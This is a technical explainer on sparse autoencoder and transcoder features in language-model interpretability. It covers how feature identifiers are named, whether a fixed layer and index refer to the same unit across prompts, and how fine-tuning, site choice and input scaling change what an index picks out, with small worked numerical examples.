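# Sparse autoencoder feature identifiers: what a fixed layer and index refer to, and whether the feature is the same unit on every prompt

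## Sparse autoencoders and how their features are numbered

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long numbered list. The items are called features, and the list is called a dictionary. Researchers identify a feature by a layer of the larger network and a position in the list, such as layer 6, feature 12345. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Researchers look at what feature 12345 does on some pieces of text, write a short description of it, and expect the description to hold when the same number appears on another prompt. This assumes that the number still refers to the same item, which is mostly a matter of bookkeeping, and that the item still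 behaves as a single unit.

### The activity of a layer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe one layer as two additions:

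new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. In GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries, so a prompt of ten tokens yields ten vectors of 768 numbers after every layer. A layer's activity is a vector of this kind, taken at one token of one prompt from an agreed place in the network, called the site. The site may be the residual stream, the output of the attention or MLP block, or the neurons inside the MLP.

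The individual entries of such a vector are often hard to interpret. Inside an MLP, each entry is a neuron with its own nonlinear function, and some neurons have a plain meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. Single entries of the residual stream are even less likely to have a plain meaning because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the model treats those particular axes as special.

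The usual explanation for why neurons mix concepts is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues argue that neurons would mix concepts even without it. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts to represent, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings. Either account gives researchers a reason to look for directions instead of neurons.

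### How the autoencoder rewrites a vector

Let x be the activity vector at the chosen site, and let n be the number of features, usually many times the number of entries in x. The encoder gives each feature i a score, the pre-activation, and turns the score into the feature's activation:

zᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ

fᵢ = σ(zᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, bᵢ is its bias, and σ is a rule that sets most scores to zero. A feature fires when its activation fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector out of the features that fired:

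x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

Each dᵢ is a decoder vector, the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction, and c is a fixed offset. Most papers stack the encoder vectors as the rows of a matrix E and the decoder vectors as the columns of a matrix D, which shortens the equations to f = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

Training adjusts these weights over a very large sample of activity vectors, 8 billion of them in the 2023 work, to make this loss small:

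loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum of activations, weighted by λ, penalises using many features. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the scale of an activation is partly a convention. With no further constraint, this rescaling would also halve the sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

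A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activity approximately, using only a few of its features at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity. The features did not capture the remaining variance, which was up to about a third of the total.

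Four versions of the rule σ are in common use:

- ReLU keeps a pre-activation that is above zero and replaces any other with zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations at each token and sets the rest to zero; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it for a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), pools a batch of N tokens and keeps the N × k largest pre-activations in the pool.
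- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues applied to sparse autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps a pre-activation in full if it exceeds a threshold θᵢ learned for that feature, and otherwise outputs zero.

The later rules also change the loss. TopK and BatchTopK need no sparsity penalty because k already fixes how many features fire. JumpReLU training penalises the number of features that fire instead of the sum of their activations. Barez and colleagues note that, among the large public collections, Gemma Scope (for Google's Gemma 2 models) uses JumpReLU and Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) uses TopK.

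### What an index picks out

The index i selects one row of the encoder matrix, one bias, the matching column of the decoder matrix and, under JumpReLU, one threshold. These are all the weights that belong to feature i alone. (Bussmann and colleagues lay their matrices out the other way round, with encoder columns and decoder rows, but the bundle is the same.)

A dictionary small enough to work by hand has three features for vectors with two entries. Let the encoder vectors be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let every bias be −0.5. For simplicity let each decoder vector equal its encoder vector, with no offset. On the input x = (2, 0) the encoder gives:

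| Index | Encoder vector | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation under ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Features 1 and 3 fire. The reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 0.56), and its squared distance from (2, 0) is 0.32.

Feature 3 doesn't improve the reconstruction here. It fires because its encoder vector points partly towards x, and it moves the reconstruction off the horizontal axis. Without it, the reconstruction would be (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued for a threshold to address this problem. Under ReLU, a weak, accidental match still makes a feature fire, and lowering the bias to prevent this also shrinks every genuine activation. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1 for each feature, feature 3 does not fire and feature 1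 keeps its activation of 1.5.

TopK with k = 1 gives the same answer on this input, but for a different reason, which affects what "feature 3" means. On the input (0.72, 0.96), the pre-activations are 0.22, 0.46 and 0.7. Feature 3 has the same score as it did on (2, 0), but this time its score is the largest of the three, so it fires. Under TopK, whether a feature fires on an input therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own weights, while under ReLU or JumpReLU it depends only on its own weights.

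During training, BatchTopK also makes a token's activations depend on the other tokens in its batch. If (2, 0) is in a batch with (3, 4), whose pre-activations are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and k is again 1, BatchTopK keeps the two largest pre-activations in the batch. Both come from (3, 4), so no feature fires on (2, 0). Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by estimating a single threshold from a number of batches and applying it to every feature, as in JumpReLU.

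### Why the numbering is arbitrary

If we swap the first and third rows of the toy encoder and the first and third columns of the decoder, the pre-activations on (2, 0) become 0.7, −0.5 and 1.5. (We would also have to swap the biases if they were not equal.) Feature 1 has become feature 3, but the reconstruction is still (1.92, 0.56) because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

The same is true at any size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, state it for trained dictionaries: permute the encoder's rows, rearrange the decoder's columns correspondingly, and the shuffled autoencoder computes the same function with the same features. Written out, with P for the matrix that carries out the shuffle and Pᵀ for the one that undoes it:

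DPᵀ σ(PEx + Pb) + c = DPᵀP σ(Ex + b) + c = Dσ(Ex + b) + c

The first step holds because σ treats all positions alike, provided that any thresholds move with their features. The one exception is when two pre-activations tie for the last place under TopK, a tie that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) breaks by index order. Exact ties should be rare enough to ignore with real activity vectors.

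The order in which a dictionary's features are numbered is arbitrary. The training code fills the rows of the encoder with random numbers. Training then adjusts each row without moving it, and the resulting feature takes the row's number. Two dictionaries from separate training runs would therefore number their features differently even if they had learned the same ones, so researchers who want to compare them have to pair features by the similarity of their vectors.

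A feature's index carries no information about what the feature does. Feature 3 in the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries responds to transit infrastructure (trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes), but its low number has nothing to do with that subject. Features 3 and 4 are no closer in meaning than features 3 and 900,000. A valid index may not even refer to a working feature. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, roughly 65 percent of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, so most of its indices refer to features that are, for practical purposes, inactive.

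### The longer name behind a layer and an index

If an index only has meaning within its dictionary, a usable name must also identify the dictionary. The public naming schemes do this in different ways.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up features of openly available models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a feature's ID consists of a model, a dictionary and an index, written MODEL@DICTIONARY:INDEX. The dictionary's name combines a layer, a short description and an author tag, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is the dictionary that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. It is one of a set of twelve dictionaries, one per layer, each numbered separately, so index 650 at layer 9 is unrelated to index 650 at layer 10.

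Neuronpedia has a page for GPT-2 small, dictionary 6-RES_SCEFR-AJT, index 12345. The configuration on the page gives details that this name abbreviates or leaves out: the dictionary's size (46,080 features), its activation rule (ReLU), the text dataset, a context length of 128 tokens, and the exact site, blocks.6.hook_resid_pre. This site is the residual stream as it enters block 6. Nothing changes the stream between blocks, so the same vector leaves block 5, and another research group could reasonably file the site under layer 5.

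Anthropic's researchers have used shorter names, which vary with what each paper needed to distinguish. In the 2023 paper, a feature has a name like A/1/3450. The letter identifies the model (the team trained two small transformers, A and B, from different random starting weights), the middle number identifies the training run of the dictionary, and the last number is the index. The names have no layer number because the models have only one layer. A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, and the most similar feature the team found in the corresponding dictionary for transformer B is B/1/1334. Neuron names follow the same style but include the word "neurons", as in A/neurons/32, to distinguish them from features.

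"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) describes three dictionaries of different sizes, all trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Because they share a model and site, a feature's name needs only the dictionary's size and an index. For example, 34M/31164353 is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and 1M/3 is the transit feature. The size is necessary because the dictionaries come from separate training runs, so an index in one doesn't identify the same feature in another. A single feature in a small dictionary may also correspond to several narrower features in a larger one.

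A layer and index alone are shorthand for a model with particular weights, a site in that model, a trained dictionary with its activation rule and any input scaling, and an index into that dictionary. This shorthand is clear within a paper that uses one dictionary per layer, but it easily becomes ambiguous elsewhere. For Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features after layer 20 at three sites, with three activation rules and at several levels of sparsity. "Layer 20, feature 500" could therefore refer to any of at least nine features in that study alone.

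### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Much recent work with numbered features uses transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features stand in for the computation between the two. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the encoder, the decoder and the sparsity penalty, and change only the target of the squared error, from x to MLP(x). Feature i is still a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder, and they label its two vectors with the superscript (l, i), for layer and index. Features can be closer to neurons than the early work suggested. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial share of the features active in late layers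 closely match individual MLP neurons.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Each feature has a single encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it contributes to. The layer number in its identifier is the layer where it takes its input, though its effects may occur many layers later. Here too, one model can have several dictionaries. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists three sets for Gemma 2 2B, one of single-layer transcoders and two cross-layer sets with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features.

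An attribution graph maps how features influenced one another, and the model's output, on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from four kinds of node: features that fired, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors, and the candidate next tokens. The strength of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight that measures its direct effect on the later one. To make these effects add up exactly, the method holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on that prompt. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then often merge nodes that seem to have the same function into a named supernode, such as "say DAG" for a prompt that the model completes with the acronym DAG. Anthropic released a library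 for making these graphs on open models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

A node in one of these graphs represents a feature at one token position of one prompt, so the same feature can appear as several nodes in a single graph. Rephrasing the prompt shifts the positions. To compare graphs for different phrasings of one fact, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) therefore sums the scores of all the nodes that carry a given feature and tracks the feature across prompts by its identifier.

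## The argument from a fixed identifier to a fixed unit

Researchers routinely track features across prompts by identifier, as *Circuit-Diff* does. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied how Gemma 2 2B represents concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. They built attribution graphs to explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues concluded that the graphs differ from prompt to prompt but share a common core. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, likewise treat features involved in addition as the same features when they appear in very different contexts.

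A tally of this kind adds up occurrences of a name. It measures how often the model does something only if the name stands for the same thing each time. The reasoning behind that assumption seldom appears in full, but it has four premises:

1. An identifier picks out one set of weights.
2. The model, site, dictionary and activation rule stay frozen between prompts, so the same function applies to every prompt.
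3. That function responds to the same concept on every prompt.
4. The feature plays the same role in the model's computation on every prompt.

The conclusion is that researchers may count, compare and average the feature across prompts as one unit. A stronger conclusion is that the unit belongs to the model, and not just to the dictionary that somebody trained on it. That needs a further premise:

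5. Another training run, or a dictionary of another size, would find the same unit.

The argument can seem to need fewer steps than it does because "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a neuron, a direction, an element of a dictionary and a component of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to a deeper ambiguity between an internal part of the model, which philosophers call the vehicle of a representation, and a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, which they call the representation's content. Matching weights are enough to make "It is the same feature on both prompts" true of the vehicle, but as a claim about content the sentence is a hypothesis about what those weights detect.

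### Four senses of "same"

The premises rely on different senses of sameness:

| Sense | What has to match | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The stored encoder vector, bias, decoder vector and any threshold | 1 and 2 |
| Same trigger | The concept on which the feature fires | 3 |
| Same role | The feature's effect on later features and on the output | 4 |
| Same content in another dictionary | A counterpart in a separately trained dictionary | 5 |

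Bricken and colleagues measured two of these senses when they compared features from different models. They compared triggers by correlating two features' activations over a fixed set of tokens, and roles by correlating the features' effects on every possible next token. The two measures often disagreed. The Arabic-script feature and its counterpart in the other model had a correlation of 0.91 for triggers but only 0.23 for roles, because small, apparently random effects on other tokens dominate the role measure. Bricken and colleagues then tried a third measure, which multiplies a feature's activation at each token by its effect on the token that actually comes next. It agreed well with the trigger measure, though it partly reflects the trigger itself. These models had only one layer, so a feature acted almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, a feature also acts through later layers,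 which makes its role even harder to summarise in one list.

For content in another dictionary, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an exact standard. Let aᵢ be the decoder vectors of one dictionary and a′ⱼ those of the other. The dictionaries are equivalent if some reordering σ pairs their features so that, for every i,

aᵢ = λᵢ a′_σ(i), with λᵢ ≠ 0

The standard allows reordering because the numbering is arbitrary, and it includes the factor λᵢ because the length of a decoder vector is partly a convention. Real dictionaries never meet this standard exactly, so researchers accept vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

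### Cases where the senses come apart

If someone shuffles the order of the features in a dictionary, index 12345 will refer to a feature with different weights, a different trigger and a different role. The dictionary still contains the same features, and the one that used to be at 12345 is now at another index.

Suppose a research group retrains its dictionary and publishes the new one under the old name, with the same layer, size and range of indices. Every identifier in earlier papers still leads to a feature without an error, but the weights behind it have changed. The old description of feature 12345 may now fit a feature with another number, or no feature in the new dictionary. In premise 1, "identifier" therefore has to mean the full identifier, including the particular trained dictionary.

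Duplicates cause a different problem, because two identifiers can then refer to features with the same trigger and the same role. In the toy dictionary of the previous section, feature 1 has encoder vector (1, 0), bias −0.5 and decoder vector (1, 0), and its activation on the input (2, 0) is 1.5. It can be replaced by two features that each have half the encoder vector and half the bias but keep the full decoder vector. Each then has an activation of 0.75, and together they contribute 1.5 × (1, 0), as before. A penalty on the sum of activations is also unchanged, so that penalty does not discourage the split. TopK and JumpReLU do discourage it, because they limit or penalise the number of features that fire. Switching off one copy removes only half of the effect, so a researcher may conclude that the feature matters less than it does. A count of active features will also include two where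 the original dictionary had one.

The most important case for the argument is a single feature with two triggers. Feature 3 of the same dictionary has encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and bias −0.5. Suppose the model's activity is (2, 0) on text about Texas and (0, 2) on text in French. The feature's activation is then 0.7 on the Texas text and 1.1 on the French text. In a set of 50 prompts of each kind, it fires on all 100. Its mean activation is 0.9, although its activation is not 0.9 on any single prompt. The weights are identical throughout and the arithmetic is correct, but the count can't be used to answer any sensible question about Texas or about French. Premises 1 and 2 hold here and premise 3 fails, so premise 3 can't follow from them.

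### Which premises need evidence

Premise 1 is close to a definition. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent, the paper's word for a numbered feature, as an encoder-decoder pair. The only question is whether someone has recorded enough information to find the pair.

Premise 2 is a condition that researchers impose and can check by comparing files and settings. If it holds, the function is the same. It can also hold only in part. For example, *Circuit-Diff* applies one frozen transcoder to a model before and after an edit that changes where the model places the Eiffel Tower, from Paris to Rome. Freezing the transcoder keeps the numbers comparable, but *Circuit-Diff* acknowledges that it does not guarantee that the features' old meanings still describe the edited model.

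A frozen function guarantees only that the same activity vector always produces the same activations. Two prompts that share a concept almost never produce the same vector, because the vector also encodes the surrounding words, the position and whatever else the model has computed by then. Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim about how the function behaves over many different vectors. The evidence on it is in the section "Whether a feature responds to the same thing in every prompt".

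Premise 3 also needs a limit on what counts as a concept. Every feature fires on some set of inputs, and "about Texas or in French" describes the troublesome feature perfectly. If any such combination counted as a concept, every feature would match one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rule this out by calling a feature interpretable only when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, described in ordinary language. This leaves some room for judgement about what counts as single. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that a description is a hypothesis, and that a good one must separate the intended concept from rival explanations. A description that fits many unrelated features equally well does not identify any of them.

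Even if premise 3 were certain, premise 4 would remain open. Bricken and colleagues point out that a dictionary is trained only on the model's activity, not on the later effects of that activity. A feature could in principle capture a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. The survey similarly separates three claims about a sentiment feature, each of which needs its own test: that it predicts a text's sentiment, that it helps steer the model's sentiment, and that it represents the model's own judgement of the text's sentiment.

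There is also a mechanical reason why frozen weights don't fix a role. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for cross-layer transcoders, writes the direct influence of one feature on a later one as a product of three factors. In the notation used here, the influence per unit of activation is

influence = e′ · (J d)

where d is the earlier feature's decoder vector and e′ the later feature's encoder vector. Both are frozen. J is a matrix that describes how a change at the earlier layer and token reaches the later layer and token, and the software computes it afresh for each prompt. Suppose d and e′ are both (1, 0) and the earlier feature has an activation of 1.5 on two prompts. On one prompt, attention carries 80 percent of the signal to the later token, so the influence is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. On the other, attention carries none of it and the influence is zero. The feature has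 the same weights and the same activation both times, but it contributes to the later feature on only one of the prompts.

Examining a feature on a single prompt can give the wrong idea of both what activates it and what it does. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) describe a feature that looks like a detector of the word "is" on one prompt. On further prompts, it fires on various small words just before "capital", and they interpret it as a feature that promotes the word "capital". The section "Whether a feature plays the same role in every prompt" discusses how well such interpretations hold up under intervention.

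No finite sample can establish that a feature is literally the same unit on every prompt, and one exception refutes it. Researchers who rely on premises 3 and 4 need only the weaker claim that exceptions are too rare to distort the result over the prompts they care about. How rare exceptions must be depends on the use. A varying role doesn't undermine a count of how often a feature fires, but the average of a feature's influence can be the same for a steady effect and for a strong one that is usually absent.

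Premise 5 is also empirical. It contains two claims, which "What happens to features when the dictionary is retrained" and "What happens to features when the dictionary is made larger" test separately. Retraining with another seed tests whether chance affects the result, and changing the dictionary's size tests whether the researcher's chosen level of detail does. A feature could pass either test and fail the other.

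### What researchers expect a dictionary to find

How much premise 5 matters depends on what a dictionary is for. The most ambitious hope is that it will uncover a model's true features. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is "some idealized set of features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries describe roughly the same features less specifically. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide further). The idea appeals partly for safety reasons. Paulo and Belrose recount that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. That check needs the whole list, which premise 5 alone would not provide, because some features could recur in every dictionary while others were missing from all of them.

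Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, which is more cautious than the phrase "true features" suggests. They did think that finding similar features in two separately trained models favoured the first view. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) identifies a gap in the case for the ambitious view. Smith considers it well supported that models represent many features as directions, but finding more directions adds little support to the claim that models represent all features that way. Smith later commented that the essay should have been more confident in rejecting the strong hypothesis.

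Others think a dictionary is one useful decomposition among several. Paulo and Belrose describe the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the space of activity, which divides it into categories that can be divided further. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Williams and colleagues defend this view on philosophical grounds. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and interpretability researchers could similarly judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, a large dictionary can divide what a small one keeps together without either having failed, because a network need not have a single correct set of parts.

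This view makes premise 5 unnecessary for many purposes, but it does not affect premises 3 and 4. A set of features may be one of many possible sets and still need each feature to mean the same thing on every prompt. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance, such as those that predict how many people click on a headline. That work does not require true features, or even features with a stable role inside the model, but it does require each feature to track one concept across headlines.

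Song and colleagues want the field to treat consistency across training runs as a goal and to measure it routinely. If each run yields different features, other groups can't replicate a finding about one of them, and researchers must label every new dictionary from scratch. Consistency would also give outsiders some reason to trust features from a dictionary trained on private data. Song and colleagues add that people who use features to steer a model or remove knowledge from it already assume that those features are stable.

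They also argue that the goal is attainable, based partly on a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Suppose every activity vector is exactly a sum of at most k features, no two different combinations of k features produce the same vector, and the data include enough different combinations. Then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must agree, up to order and scale. Trained dictionaries only approximate these conditions, and their reconstructions are far from perfect, so the theorem gives reason to hope for consistency in real models but doesn't guarantee it.

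Song and colleagues ask for agreement between runs with the same data and the same design. Someone who regards dictionaries as one useful decomposition among several could accept that requirement and still expect dictionaries of different sizes to divide the activity differently. But recurrence can't replace the earlier premises, because according to the survey it does not validate a feature's meaning. For example, a feature that fires on both Texas and French could appear in every run.

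## What must stay frozen for an identifier to keep its reference

A feature's activation is the last step in a chain of calculations. With a scaling step s added to the encoder formula from the first section, the chain is:

x = model(prompt), read at the site

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · s(x) + bᵢ)

Premises 1 and 2 hold when the model's weights, the site, the scaling, the dictionary's weights, and the rule, including any threshold, all stay the same. A change in any of them is easy to overlook, because the software still accepts index 12345 and returns a number. The toy dictionary from the first section, with encoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and biases of −0.5, is small enough to show each failure by hand.

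### The model's weights

The model most often changes through fine-tuning. Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further, and others then tune the chat model for code or mathematics. Training a new dictionary for every version takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply the base model's dictionary to the tuned model.

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model also works on its chat version, using middle layers of three models. They replaced the chat model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, although more of its features fired. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.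 The transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually far from the base model's. Even the successful dictionaries could not reconstruct tokens with exceptionally long activity vectors. These made up fewer than 1 percent of tokens, and many were the marker that opens a text.

Good reconstruction does not show that each index still behaves as before, so *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, also compared single features. It correlated a feature's activations on the base model with the same index's activations on a tuned model, over the same tokens. The table gives its results and those that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) report in *Llama Scope* for one of their dictionaries. "Loss added" is the increase in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activity.

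| Dictionary's own model | Tuned model | Loss added, own model | Loss added, tuned model | Mean same-index correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics version | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | Python version | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct version | 0.162 | 0.090 | not reported |

He and colleagues warn against concluding that the Llama dictionary works better on the model it was not made for, even though it seems to. They tested the tuned model on chat text, where an imperfect reconstruction harms predictions less. On Gemma, a constant vector would have reconstructed the activity better than the dictionary did. About a tenth of the sampled features still kept a correlation above 0.8, though the project could not rule out that this was noise. Roughly 48 percent of the Gemma dictionary's features never fired on the base model over the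 test sample, compared with 0.1 percent on the Python version. Most of the "dead" indices therefore fired on the Python version, if only weakly, without any change to the dictionary.

Fine-tuning can change a model's feature activations a great deal while barely changing its activation vectors. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and encoded its activations with sparse autoencoders made for the untuned model. After 2,000 training examples on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the layer 22 vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with those of the untuned model, where 1 means the same direction. The average for the feature activations was only 0.557. At layer 7, the two figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

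Thresholds can produce this kind of gap. Suppose each toy feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, and tuning moves the vector for some prompt from (1.05, 0.3) to (0.95, 0.6), a cosine similarity of 0.96. Before tuning, feature 1 scores 0.55 and fires, while feature 3 scores 0.37 and does not. After tuning, feature 1 scores 0.45 and no longer fires, while feature 3 scores 0.55 and does. The activations go from (0.55, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.55), which have a cosine similarity of zero. Low similarity between feature activations can therefore come from many small threshold crossings, and does not necessarily mean that the model has reorganised what it represents.

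The base model must also stay frozen, because changing it can make a feature's published description wrong even if the feature's index and weights stay the same. The encoder takes a dot product with whatever vector it receives, so "Texas" correctly describes feature 1 only while the model represents text about Texas along (1, 0). Suppose the base model's activity is (2, 0) on text about Texas and (0, 2) on French text, and fine-tuning swaps the two. Feature 1 now has an activation of 1.5 on French text, the same as it used to have on text about Texas, so its description is wrong.

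The effect is less extreme in real models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was only about 9 percent worse than with dictionaries trained on the chat models. They then looked at the tokens on which the two versions' activity differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13 to 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary allows 100 active features per token, so the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

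In a case study on harmful requests, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless instructions in a base model, then did the same for its chat version. Only 5 features were on both lists. Part of the difference may come from formatting, since the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plainer one. They interpret the result as fine-tuning putting existing concepts to new uses instead of creating new ones. Whether or not they are right, relying on the base model's feature descriptions is a problem because the features fire on different text after fine-tuning.

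A dictionary's fit can also worsen gradually. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept a dictionary frozen while a model went through five rounds of training on text generated by its own previous version. A control model trained on real text for the same length of time. On Pythia-160M, the dictionary's reconstruction was worse than on the control, and the gap grew with every round. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction got only slightly worse at layer 5 but much worse at layer 19, so a good fit at one layer does not show that the fit holds at others.

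None of this rules out using one dictionary on a changing model, provided that the change is what the researcher wants to measure. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats a frozen dictionary as a "fixed coordinate system" and records how far each feature's value moves as the model learns new tasks. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, go further and train a single dictionary on pooled activity from a base model and all its later checkpoints, so that it suits no version better than the rest by design. They then freeze it and compute, for each feature,

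drift = mean activation at the last checkpoint − mean activation at the start

The features that grew most responded to formatting, such as breaks between reasoning steps. When Du and colleagues added those features' decoder vectors to the base model's activations, its accuracy on answers in the required format rose from 0.050 to 0.192, close to the trained model's 0.175. The identifiers had evidently picked out directions that affect this accuracy. The direction stays constant in such a study, but the feature's description may not stay true at every checkpoint.

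### The site

All the vectors in a model's residual stream have the same length, so a dictionary trained on one layer will run on any other. Suppose the toy dictionary was trained on the stream before a certain block, where the vector is (2, 0), and the block adds (−1.2, 1.6) to give (0.8, 1.6). Feature 1 is the strongest before the block, with an activation of 1.5, but it falls to 0.3 after the block, where feature 3 is the strongest at 1.26. Somebody who reads the stream one block too late gets a plausible list of active features, but from a dictionary that wasn't trained on the vectors at that point.

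The mistake is easy to make because research groups number the same place differently. Kissane and colleagues' "resid_pre layer 16" on Mistral-7B would be layer 15 in the scheme of He and colleagues, who number the residual stream by the block it has just left. The transcoders in *Llama Scope* are also easy to misapply, because they take the stream after the model's own normalisation step as input and give wrong values on the raw stream.

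### Input scaling and normalisation

Activity vectors vary in length from one layer to another, and training is easier when they are all of roughly the same size. He and colleagues multiply each vector by a constant S before it enters the dictionary:

S = √D / (average length of x)

where D is the number of entries in x. Anyone who uses the dictionary later has to apply the same constant.

Suppose the toy dictionary was trained on activations multiplied by S = 0.4. The raw vector (2, 0) should then enter it as (0.8, 0), which gives scores of 0.3, −0.5 and −0.02, so under ReLU only feature 1 fires. Without the scaling, the scores are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.7, and feature 3 fires too, because the bias was learned for smaller vectors and no longer keeps its score below zero.

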